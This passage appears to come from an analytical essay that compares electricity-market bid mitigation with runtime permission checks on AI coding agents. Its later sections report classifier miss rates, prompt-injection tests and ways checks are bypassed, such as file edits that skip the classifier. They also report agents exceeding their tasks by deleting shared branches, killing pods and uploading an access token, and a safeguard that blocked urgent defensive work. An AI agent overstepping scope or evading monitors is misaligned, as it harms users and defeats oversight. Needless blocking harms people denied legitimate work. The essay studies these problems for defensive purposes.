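Replacing an agent's call with a different one is the closest match to mitigation, but it is also the hardest response to copy because it usually changes the work the agent does. When a market operator lowers a plant's bid, the plant still delivers the same product to the same customers. The lower bid changes the price, which the operator can correct later with a payment.

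A few kinds of call have a natural substitute. If an invoice is for $4,000 and the agent asks to pay $40,000, the software could pay $4,000. It could move a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft. Whether even these substitutes are suitable depends on the task. Moving a file to the recycle bin is wrong if a customer has a legal right to have the data erased, or if the agent is trying to free space on a full disk.

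Doing nothing can also cause harm. For example, an agent that monitors a freezer can cause a loss by leaving the temperature alone. The grid operator avoids this problem because its default keeps the plant running.

The software also has to tell the agent about the replacement. Otherwise, an agent whose email was saved as a draft instead of sent may wait for a reply, or tell a customer that the email has gone out. The check might pass each later step because it is consistent with the agent's false belief.

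A company could choose a fallback for each task before it starts, much as a grid operator calculates reference levels before the auction. For a move to a new database, the fallback might be to keep the old one running and make no further changes. Someone who knows the system would have to write the fallback, and it might stop being safe partway through the task.

### Stopping halfway

Suppose an agent has to move customer orders to a new database. It stops the website from taking new orders, copies the records, verifies the copy, directs the website to the new database, and then lets orders in again. If a check blocks the agent after the first step, the company can't sell anything. If it blocks the agent after the website has switched, going back to the old database could lose any orders that have come in since.

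Limits on running totals make this more likely, because a total is highest near the end of a task, when the agent is often restoring normal service. An agent that opens a firewall to install updates may reach its limit on changes just before it closes the firewall. Blocking that last change would leave the system less secure than blocking the first change or blocking nothing.

The simplest protection is to check the whole plan before the agent takes a step that is hard to reverse. The company could also reserve part of the limit for cleanup, so that closing the firewall doesn't use up changes allowed for installing the updates. Where the software allows it, the agent could make all the changes in one transaction.

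None of this helps if the agent is following planted instructions and describes its actions as cleanup. The set-aside steps therefore need to be specific, such as restoring the exact firewall settings from before the task. An attacker could easily exploit permission to "make any changes needed to finish".

### False alarms in an emergency

The gas spikes suggest that false alarms will cluster on unusual days, because a reference built from ordinary days is least accurate then. A delay may also do the most damage on those days. During a break-in, for example, a security agent might properly reset hundreds of passwords, close accounts and disconnect servers, which would look like an attack on any other day.

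Suppose an agent makes 1,000 legitimate calls on a normal day and the check wrongly stops 1% of them. At three minutes each, an employee can review those ten calls in half an hour. In an emergency, the agent makes 5,000 legitimate calls and the check wrongly stops 20% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 calls would take 50 hours. If there is only one such day in a year, the check's false alarm rate for the year is still about 1.3%, so a company that looks only at the average would miss the problem.

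In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer techtipsy describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product while hackers were attacking refrigerators in Estonia. The agent found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it from finishing the job. This is one person's account, and the safeguard was meant to prevent misuse of the model, not to catch a misbehaving agent, but it still blocked defensive work when that work was unusually urgent. techtipsy adds that criminals can use models without safeguards.

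Relaxing every check in an emergency would be dangerous, because an attacker could fake one. Electricity sellers can similarly report a higher gas price than they paid, so FERC's 2016 rule raises the cap only as far as a plant's verified cost. A company could likewise require evidence from outside the agent, such as an alarm from a separate monitoring system, and then allow only the actions that the emergency calls for. For example, a security agent might be able to close accounts freely but still need approval to create one.

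The exemptions also have to be set up in advance, because an agent may need an answer within minutes. California asked for its waiver a month after the February 2014 spike, and FERC granted it eight days later, which was quick for a regulator. FERC's conditions are a more useful model than its timetable. The waiver had to be limited in scope, solve a concrete problem and avoid harm to others, and it expired by the end of April.

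### Who could appeal, and who would pay

Dynegy could take its case to an arbitrator and then to FERC, and it could cite a published rule on what NYISO owed. Someone whose agent fails a check may have no such appeal or rule. techtipsy complains that getting an exemption from the safeguard takes several business days and requires providing an identity document and giving up any special data-retention terms, and that the request may still be refused.

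The agent could give a reason for its call, but that reason might come from the same text that misled it. The user is better placed to appeal, since the user knows the purpose of the task and suffers if it fails. Outsiders may suffer too. A supplier may never learn that a check held up its payment, and it has no more say in the matter than plants A and B had in the cut to C's bid.

An appeal requires a record of what the check compared the call with, including which version of the rules it used. Dynegy could show that its bid was valid because it had agreed on new reference levels with NYISO's staff before the auction. If a check relies on a language model's unrecorded assessment of what looks normal, nobody can later tell whether an error came from an outdated reference or a bad decision.

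Deciding who should pay for a mistake is harder. The company that supplies the check has a reason to block too much if it pays only for attacks that get through, and to let too much pass if it pays only for false alarms. Under the Dynegy arbitrator's principle, that the party making the error bears the risk, the supplier would pay for both. This would give it a reason to reduce both kinds of error, though it would probably raise the price of the service.

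New York's formula could keep such payments manageable because it covers the direct loss and leaves out most of the consequences. The arbitrator also refused to compensate Dynegy for profits it said it had lost at other units. Under the same approach, if a check wrongly delayed an invoice, the supplier of the check would repay a $300 late fee but not the value of a contract the company lost because of the delay. This method would not work for techtipsy's one-line fix. If hackers use the flaw before the engineer can repair it, there is no direct charge like the late fee to repay, and nearly all of the loss is a consequence.

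## Whether mitigation restrains sellers, and what it misses

Grid operators' software rarely cuts a bid. In 2025, ISO New England cut bids in 399 of the 1,935,585 asset-hours subject to mitigation. That is 0.02% of the total and 0.3% of the roughly 132,000 asset-hours that failed a structural test. The operator's annual report gives both percentages as the share of all asset-hours, but only 0.02% matches these counts.

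The rate varies enormously from one kind of check to another:

| Check in New England | Tolerance above the reference level | Asset-hours covered | Asset-hours with cut bids | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that the operator dispatches manually | 10% | 1,106 | 210 | 19% |
| Plants that the operator starts for local reliability | 10% | 2,088 | 25 | 1.2% |
| Plants of pivotal companies (the general test) | $100 or 300%, whichever is lower | Over 60,000 in an average year | 31 | About 0.05% |

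From 2021 to 2025, the general test led to cuts in only 206 asset-hours, 175 of them in 2022 and 31 in 2025.

The general test probably finds so little partly because its limit is so loose, but it also applies in a different situation from manual dispatch. When the operator dispatches a plant manually, it needs that particular plant to fix a short-term problem, and the owner may not have seen the order coming. The general test covers every running plant of a pivotal company, including many that have no effect on the price, and the software cuts a bid only if it changes the price. Reliability plants have the same 10% tolerance as manually dispatched plants, yet the software cut their bids about one-sixteenth as often. But about 90% of the real-time reliability hours were in southeastern Massachusetts, so careful bidding by a few owners may explain the low rate.

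### Why a low count is ambiguous

Suppose plant C in the three-plant town is pivotal in 50 hours a year, and the software never cuts its bid. C costs $35 per MWh to run and can bid up to $135 without failing the conduct test. There are at least three possible explanations:

- C would bid $500 without the check, and bids $135 because of it.
- C would bid $120 with or without the check.
- C would bid $36 with or without the check, because its owner has sold the power in advance at a fixed price.

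In the first case the check saves buyers $365 on every MWh. In the second it lets C keep a large markup, and in the third it is unnecessary. The check cuts no bids in any of the three cases, so telling them apart would require knowing what C would have bid without it.

### Comparing bids on either side of the cutoff

Fusar Bassini and colleagues found a way to estimate this from real bids. In New England, the conduct test applies to a company when its residual supply index falls below 1. Companies with indexes of 1.01 and 0.99 have almost the same market power, but only the one at 0.99 faces the test. If bids are suddenly lower just below the cutoff, the test is probably the reason. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

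The researchers used hourly real-time bids from March 2018 to December 2019. They looked at the highest price in each plant's bid, because a single step that fails can cost the plant its whole bid. They then fitted this equation:

highest bid = a + b × checked + c × distance + d × (distance × checked) + e × reference level + f × gas price

"Checked" is 1 if the conduct test applies and 0 if it doesn't. "Distance" measures how far the index is from the cutoff. The terms with c and d account for gradual changes in bids as a company's market power grows, so b measures only the sudden change at the cutoff. If b is negative, sellers bid less when the test switches on.

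The researchers used congestion instead of the supply index for New York. They estimated each plant's reference level from its bids over the previous 90 days, because these levels are confidential in both markets.

The analysis had three main versions. The first used only observations close to the cutoff, such as an index between 0.8 and 1.2 in New England. The second replaced the sharp cutoff with a probability of being checked, because sellers don't receive notice that the test applies and even large companies can't predict it exactly. The third used a wider range of observations.

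| Result | New England, sharp | New England, probability | New England, wide | New York, sharp | New York, probability | New York, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in highest bid, whole market | −$1.10 | −$1.44 | −$0.66 | −$0.96 | −$0.80 | −$2.07 |
| Bidders with a significant change | 26 of 74 | 24 of 74 | 40 of 74 | 17 of 75 | 10 of 75 | 15 of 75 |
| Median change among those bidders | −$4.39 | −$5.03 | −$2.62 | −$8.64 | −$9.87 | −$4.58 |

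None of the market-wide changes is statistically significant. In New England's sharp version, the 95% range runs from a drop of $2.39 to a rise of $0.19 (standard error $0.66), so the true effect could be zero, but a large average effect near the cutoff is unlikely. New York's range is wider, from a drop of $4.93 to a rise of $3.01, which makes its result much less informative.

Some individual companies did respond. In New England, about a third of bidders changed their bids by a statistically significant amount in the first two versions. The study's abstract gives 30–40% for each market, but its detailed results for New York range from 13% to 23%. A few of the bidders counted as responding will be false positives, since about four in 75 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

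Some of the significant changes were increases. In New York's sharp version, a quarter of the responding bidders raised their highest bids by $8.60 or more when the check applied, which is hard to explain as deterrence. In New England, at least three quarters of the responding bidders lowered their bids. The evidence that the test restrains some companies is therefore much stronger for New England, although a cut of $4 or $5 is small compared with a tolerance of up to $100.

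The responding companies in New England had a median capacity of 243.5 MW, compared with 99.3 MW for the whole sample. Larger companies are pivotal more often and are probably better at predicting when they will be. They also know the results of the day-ahead auction by the time they revise their real-time bids.

Fusar Bassini and colleagues conclude that successful deterrence does not explain why mitigation is so rare. Their study design doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose C's owner can't tell whether C's index will be 0.99 or 1.01 and bids cautiously in both cases. The check is restraining the owner, but C's bids don't jump at the cutoff. The same problem arises in New York City, where the check is always on, so there are no unchecked hours for comparison. The study is good evidence that most sellers don't become noticeably more careful when the test switches on, but weaker evidence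 about the effect of having a test at all.

The results also do not apply far from the cutoff. During an extreme heat wave, a company could be certain that it was pivotal and bid up to the limit. The researchers cite an earlier simulation in which bidders who knew about the check did this. The New York data did not include the plants' locations, so the researchers used average congestion across the market in the previous hour. In some alternative versions of the New York analysis, the estimated change became an increase.

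### Simulating tighter limits

The same researchers also simulated New England's real-time market for 2019 to see how often stricter rules would have led to cuts. The simulation covered the 8,493 hours without congestion or other kinds of mitigation.

| Rules | Conduct limit | Impact limit | Hours with cut bids | Average price drop in those hours | Buyers' savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $100 or 300% | $100 or 200% | 0 | – | – |
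| Tighter impact test | $100 or 300% | $50 or 150% | 5 | $23.06 | $1.7 million |
| Tighter conduct test | $50 or 150% | $100 or 200% | 15 | $39.35 | $9.6 million |
| Both slightly tighter | $75 or 200% | $90 or 175% | 15 | $35.37 | $8.6 million |
| No structural test | $100 or 300% | $100 or 200% | 32 | $64.68 | $31.4 million |

Under the current rules, at least one company was pivotal in 16.3% of the hours, and bids failed the conduct test in 9.7%. None of those bids raised the price enough to fail the impact test. Some sellers therefore bid above the conduct limit, which they would not have done if fear of the penalty were the main reason for the low count. However, some very high bids are harmless, because sellers use them to signal that part of a plant is unavailable.

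Dropping the structural test had the largest effect because mitigation then also applied to companies that were not pivotal. All the extra cuts came in November and December 2019, when demand was high and many plants were unavailable. The researchers argue that these price spikes did not reflect scarcity, because New England has a separate procedure for raising prices in a shortage. Higher costs could still explain some of the spikes. The estimated reference levels were averages of old bids, so a plant whose fuel had recently become more expensive could appear to be charging a markup.

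The savings estimate is also rough because the model ignores start-up costs and transmission limits and assumes that sellers would not change their bids under stricter rules. Most of what buyers save is money that sellers lose, so it is not a net gain to society. Even without the structural test, the average price over the year fell by less than 1%, from $31.35 to $31.07. The simulation is reasonable evidence that New England could tighten its conduct limit without constantly cutting bids, but weaker evidence that doing so would save a particular sum.

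### The monitor's evidence of competition

New England's internal market monitor judges the market by its prices as well as by how many bids are cut. It estimates the real-time markup by comparing bids with costs, much as it does for the day-ahead auction. The markup was 5.9% in 2025, or about $4 on a demand-weighted average price of $72.21, compared with 6.8% in 2024 and −3.6% in 2023.

The monitor also estimates the share of capacity that owners withheld by pricing it too high. This share, which resembles the external monitor's output gap, averaged 1.3% in 2025, about the same as in earlier years. Neither markups nor withholding rose consistently when supply was tight, which is when sellers with market power have the most to gain.

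These measures are more informative than the count of cut bids because they include markups that passed the tests. But they don't show that mitigation kept prices low, since competition or contracts may have done so. Fusar Bassini and colleagues report that nearly 70% of New England's generation in 2024 did not respond to price, and they partly attribute such inflexibility to contracts between sellers and buyers.

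Averages can also hide short periods of abuse. If a company raised the price by $100 in each of 50 hours, the simple average for the year would rise by only $0.57. The monitor notes that the 5.9% markup is below its tightest mitigation limit of 10%, but this comparison is not very meaningful because the limit applies to one plant's bid, while the markup is a market-wide average.

Since its report for 2022, the monitor has asked ISO New England to review the limits, because they allow "considerable latitude" and have "little empirical support". It also wants to end an exemption in the day-ahead auction for plants that have not sold capacity (a promise to be available).

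The two sets of findings are compatible. Most sellers in New England bid fairly close to cost, and the general test seems to contribute little to that in ordinary hours. Nobody has shown how well the test would work in a crisis when several large companies knew they were pivotal.

### JPMorgan's low bids

Conduct tests check for bids that are too high. A JPMorgan subsidiary made tens of millions of dollars in California with bids that were in part far too low, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). The subsidiary controlled old gas plants that rarely ran because running them usually cost more than the day-ahead price of about $30 to $35/MWh.

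The money came from guarantee payments, which top up plants whose sales don't cover their bids. At the time, California's grid operator, CAISO, let a seller ask for up to twice its estimated cost for a plant's minimum output. At one plant in Huntington Beach, JPMorgan asked $8,199 for the first 91 MWh, or about $90 per MWh. Software would not normally choose a plant at that price, so JPMorgan bid −$30 per MWh for everything above the minimum, offering to pay buyers to take the power.

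Suppose JPMorgan offered a plant's minimum output of 100 MW at $90 and another 100 MW at −$30. The average was $30, below a market price of $35, so the software scheduled all 200 MW. The next day, JPMorgan would bid slightly above the real-time price for the extra output, and the software often reduced the plant to its minimum. CAISO then owed the full $90 for the minimum output, on top of what the plant earned in the market.

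On September 22, 2010, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. A guarantee payment of $159,987 turned that loss into a profit of $125,382. Over about seven months, two units lost $7.6 million at market prices but made $27 million after guarantee payments. In October 2010, staff projected to executives that the company would make $1.5 to $2 billion in profits through 2018 if the method worked at each of its California plants.

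A test for excessive bids would have detected little here, because the high part of the bid was within the limit of twice the estimated cost and the low part was the lowest price the rules allowed. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the market software. Limiting the bid for minimum output to 10% above cost, instead of 100%, would have helped by lowering the price from $90 to about $50. But the main fault was in the formula for guarantee payments, and CAISO had to change its rules to correct it.

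JPMorgan used 12 strategies, several of which exploited the fact that the software schedules plants within their physical limits. In one, it bid −$30 for the last hours of a day and $999 for the first two hours of the next. The software planned one day at a time, so it scheduled the plant for the evening without taking the second bid into account. Because the plant could only reduce its output gradually, CAISO then had to pay $999 for power worth about $12.

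In Michigan, JPMorgan raised a plant's stated minimum running time from four hours to 20 after learning that MISO, the region's grid operator, had scheduled the plant. The plan would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but a MISO employee overrode the software. Limits on stated running times, like New England's, are aimed at this kind of bid.

The market monitors in both regions noticed the payments and referred them to FERC. The grid operators made five requests for rule changes in 2011 and 2012, and FERC granted them all. The changes did not end the problem, since JPMorgan began 10 of the 12 strategies while FERC's staff were investigating. Each day's results also helped the company predict how the software would respond to the next bid.

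Asking for an explanation of the bids did not help much either. When California's monitor asked, JPMorgan's staff said they wanted the plants to be scheduled and to respond to real-time prices, but did not mention the guarantee payments.

In the 2013 settlement, JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. FERC relied on a general ban on manipulation, which can cover conduct that no specific market rule forbids. FERC had explained in 2006 that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive", because people keep inventing new methods. Such a ban can also cover conduct that a program was never designed to detect, but JPMorgan returned the profits only after an investigation of nearly two years.

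### Gaps in PJM's caps

In the mid-Atlantic region, PJM's mitigation holds a plant to its cost-based bid. The *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), by the market's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, rates the structure of PJM's local markets as "not competitive" but sellers' behavior as competitive. To make mitigation effective, the monitor recommends that PJM run every plant that fails the three-supplier test on its cost-based bid. The monitor has given this recommendation high priority since 2024, but PJM has not adopted it.

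The recommendation implies that a plant can fail the test and still run on a bid other than its cost-based one. Suppose a plant has a cost-based bid of $40 for all its output and a second bid of $30 for the first half and $200 for the rest. If the software chose whichever bid was cheaper at low output, it would choose the second. The plant could then charge $200 when PJM needed more power, even though it had failed the test.

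Even when a cap is strictly applied, how tightly it restrains sellers depends on the costs it allows. Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.35 of PJM's average 2025 price of $50.73 to items related to market power. That is within a cent of the sum of four components in the monitor's breakdown of the price: markups above cost ($3.56), markdowns below cost (−$3.72), a 10% addition that PJM allows in cost-based bids ($3.12) and maintenance ($3.40). If the monitor calculated the figure this way, the markups and markdowns nearly cancel out, and the $6.35 comes almost entirely from the 10% addition and maintenance, which the rules accept as costs.

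Another gap arises because PJM sometimes schedules plants before the day-ahead auction, for instance when it expects difficult conditions. Monitoring Analytics' *Offer Capping for Resources Scheduled Prior to the Day Ahead Energy Market* (2025) notes that the owners of these plants can still update their bids afterwards. An owner that knows PJM needs its plant has a reason to raise the price. JPMorgan did something similar in California, where it raised one plant's price from less than $50 to $1,000 after CAISO gave notice that it would order the plant to run. PJM presented a solution for the first phase of its work on the problem at a committee meeting in July 2025, according to its *Draft Minutes, Market Implementation Committee Special Session* (2025).

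### Plants that don't run

If a seller withholds a plant physically by falsely reporting that it is broken, there is no bid for the conduct test to check. Lowering the plant's price wouldn't help, because the owner says it can't run. MISO has separate conduct limits for physical withholding, but a program can't inspect the plant to confirm that it is broken.

There is little evidence about how often sellers do this. New England's monitor found no sign that physical withholding had materially affected the new day-ahead market for reserves, but that is only one part of the region's electricity market. The monitor's 1.3% figure for withheld capacity covers capacity withheld through high-priced offers, not false outages, and leaves out slow-starting plants that were switched off.

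The 2019 simulation shows how much outages can matter. In November of that year, 16.5% of New England's real-time capacity was unavailable, compared with an average of 8.7% over the year, and an unusually high number of companies became pivotal. Fusar Bassini and colleagues did not examine whether the outages were genuine. Nothing in their results suggests that they weren't, but a study of bids alone would produce the same results either way.

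Under the rules, an owner can also profit from a long outage that doesn't affect the energy price. Plants that have sold capacity in New England must offer it unless they are "physically unavailable", a term the rules don't define clearly. According to the monitor, an owner can keep a plant out of service and still collect capacity payments, which has led to enforcement cases. The monitor wants a clearer definition and a requirement that owners give up the obligation or pay a penalty if a plant can't deliver for a long time. Investigators could check an owner's claim against a clearer definition, but they would still have to establish the plant's condition.

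### Trades in another market

Most grid operators see power bids but not the trades that sellers make elsewhere. *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks* models small test networks in which a company that owns several gas-fired plants can use its gas purchases to create a shortage at one of them. Power prices then rise where transmission lines are full, and the company earns more overall. None of its power bids fails the conduct test, so the software leaves them unchanged.

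The simulation shows that this is possible, but not that companies do it. The clearest example has only three points on the power grid, and its prices and capacities were chosen to make the effect visible. In a larger test network, the most profitable bids still raised power prices, but it was hard to tell from the bids whether they were anticompetitive. A real monitor would have the same difficulty, because a company can have good reasons to buy extra gas before a cold day.

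FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* includes a settlement with Green Plains over a related tactic in the gas market. The company was accused of selling gas in Michigan at a loss or for almost no profit in four months of 2023 to benefit its financial positions. It agreed to pay a $927,900 penalty and accept limits on its trading, but neither admitted nor denied a violation. The case illustrates why a monitor may need to see a company's financial positions as well as its sales, because the gas sales on their own would look like poor business decisions.

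### Alarm counts and blind spots in agent checks

Suppose a runtime check stops three of an AI agent's 100,000 tool calls in a month. The agent may be well behaved, the limits may be too loose, or the harmful calls may be of a kind the check doesn't measure. A company can investigate this more directly than a grid operator can. It could run the agent's software in an isolated copy of its systems, insert 100 calls it knows are harmful, and count how many the check stops. If the check stops only 40, the low count from real work doesn't show that the agent is well behaved.

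The company could also borrow the cutoff comparison. If payments above $500 get a close check, an unusual number of payments between $490 and $500 would suggest that someone is avoiding the check. Finding no such cluster would be weaker evidence, because an agent that doesn't know about the limit has no reason to stay below it. An agent with no memory of earlier tasks can't learn from a payment that was blocked last week, although a person giving it instructions can.

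JPMorgan's method has a simple counterpart in sales. Suppose an agent may give discounts of up to 50% and refunds of up to $600. On a $1,000 order it could do both, so the customer would pay $500 and get $600 back. Each action is within its limit, but the company would have paid the customer $100 to take its goods. A check would catch this if it measured the company's net receipts from each order.

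The timing gap at PJM is also a known problem in computer security. An agent might submit a harmless script for approval and then edit the file before running it. The software can prevent this by storing a digital fingerprint of the approved script and running only a script that matches it. The same precaution works for a payment if the approval names the exact payee and amount.

An agent's failures to act are harder to deal with. If a security agent sees signs of a break-in and doesn't report them, the check has no action to inspect. The company would need a separate source of information, such as a second monitoring system, or test alarms that the agent should always report.

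Effects that cross between systems raise the same difficulty as the gas trades. An agent that rents computing capacity for a research team could stay within its budget and still use up the machines another team needs for an urgent security scan. The agent's spending check would pass, and the check on the scanning agent would register only a delay, so someone would have to look at both systems to find the cause.

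## Runtime checks on AI agents in use: measured performance and outside scrutiny

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell a coding agent that can work for hours while a second AI model approves or blocks its riskier actions. Both companies have published error rates for these checks, and university researchers have independently tested the same products.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, software makes that decision. According to Anthropic, the software first sorts tool calls by type. Calls that only read, such as a code search, go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside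 the project. This sorting is a simple structural test, because it depends on what a type of call can do and not on whether a particular call looks wrong.

The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a call. It also removes the results of earlier calls, where an attacker may have planted instructions. The first of the classifier's two stages answers yes or no without reasoning and is biased toward blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons before deciding.

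| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous calls missed, from 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous calls through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had permitted. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

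When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software hands the decision to the user. Anthropic does not report how much delay the classifier adds.

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working on practice code, so they had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects,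 but the gap between them and auto mode is very large.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had evaded it, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Apollo had kept secret. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the user's own computer. It can read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access and needs permission for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent grants or refuses that permission. The reviewing agent runs GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting and considers the user's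 intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.

OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of its internal use that can be set beside New England's count of cut bids:

| | New England, 2025 | OpenAI's snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,935,585 asset-hours | 10,000 actions |
| Sent on for a closer check | About 132,000 (7%) | 720 (7%) |
| Bids cut or actions refused | 399 (0.02%) | 7 (0.07%) |

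The two 7% figures match by coincidence, but in both systems a simple test of the situation screens out most cases, and the closer check rarely intervenes. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, it would have asked 720 times.

In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% are probably mostly false alarms, though users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its task, and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections meant to run an attacker's code or send data out. The latter share falls to 90.2% when the test includes attempts to delete or tamper with data, but OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block. OpenAI tracks how much delay the reviewer adds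 but does not publish the figure.

Each company chose its own cases, so these rates cannot be used to judge which company's check is better. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran both products on the same 72 prompt injections, ten times each. With Auto-review, 5.83% of attacks on Codex succeeded, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even with permission checks switched off, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode itself contributed.

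### Vague requests

The checks performed much worse on requests that left the limits of the task unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in a system that also held other people's similar jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the request and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones.

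One reason was a gap in the structural test. When the command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs, which had the same effect. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that never reached the classifier, and 51 of those exceeded the request. Even among the actions it examined, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the request. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

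In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified the main cause in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third agent, Qwen Code. They then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the checks judge the same recorded actions again.

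| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The checks therefore had no reference behavior to compare these actions with, and using stronger models did not reliably help. Both kinds of error fell once the rule was available. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no actions outside those limits in 384 runs.

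This is the best evidence so far that an agreed scope does for an agent what a reference level does for a power plant. The study probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key. A real user may forget a limit or get one wrong, and the study did not test incomplete statements.

Some errors remained because the check lacked facts about the target. For example, a command to cancel job 4819 doesn't show who owns the job. In a separate comparison of nine models, checks missed 60% of wrongful cancellations when given the rule but not the results of the agent's earlier searches, and 4% when given both. Anthropic withholds such results from its classifier to defend against planted instructions, but this also makes wrongful actions harder to detect.

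Codex's reviewer made a different kind of mistake. It approved 16 of the 30 actions that it rated as medium risk and recognized as probably unauthorized by the user, usually because the effect looked small or reversible. Electricity markets deliberately work this way, letting a bid that fails the conduct test stand if it barely affects the price. But deleting a colleague's file without permission is wrong even if the file is small, so an impact test suits limits on quantities better than limits on whose property the agent may touch.

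### Observing what a command does

The text of a command may not show what the command does. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete temporary files, but a file in the project determines what the command deletes, and that may include source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a check called Caper that runs each shell command before deciding whether to keep its effects. The agent works in an isolated container. Caper saves the container's state, runs the command and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which outside connections it attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

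The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Inside Claude Code, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Caper blocked the command in 2% of the safe twins. Both checks used the same OpenAI model, so the 62.7% figure does not measure auto mode with Anthropic's own classifier. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the harm was not always hidden, Caper lowered the harm rate only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

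The median delay for Caper's decisions was 3.2 seconds, about the same as for a version that read only text. Caper resembles a grid operator's impact test in that both calculate or observe the result of an action before it takes effect. It has the usual limits of a sandbox, and a malicious tool could also detect the test and delay its harmful actions.

### Two incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' mistakes. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server. In the version Anthropic adapted for publication, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the copies on the user's own machine.

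A structural test would have flagged this deletion because other people might depend on the branches. A conduct test that counted deletions might well have passed it, since a cleanup normally involves many. A written scope limiting the agent to local branches would have caught it. An impact test could have listed any commits (saved changes) that existed nowhere else. Anthropic expects auto mode to block such a deletion because the request was vague. But in Ji and colleagues' branch-cleanup tasks, auto mode let through 17 of the 22 actions that exceeded the request.

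In the second incident, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs. It had also lined up deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode stopped it in time. A simple limit on the number of processes it could kill would probably have been enough, but an impact test would also have shown that the jobs were still running, which is more useful to know.

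Counting would have failed in another case from the log, in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The upload took one call and a few characters of data. To distinguish it from a routine upload, a check would have had to identify the token as a secret or test whether the agent was allowed to send it there.

### What a check can enforce

Some rules can't be enforced by any runtime check, however accurate. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that a check can enforce only safety properties if it decides on each action before it happens, can't undo actions, and must never interfere with an agent that is following the rule. A safety property is a rule that an agent can break only at a definite moment, after which nothing it does can repair the breach. To enforce the rule, the check must also be able to recognize that moment from its records.

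A $1,000 daily limit on payments to any one recipient is a safety property. The check keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks the first payment that would exceed the limit. A rule against sending anything after the user withdraws access is also a safety property.

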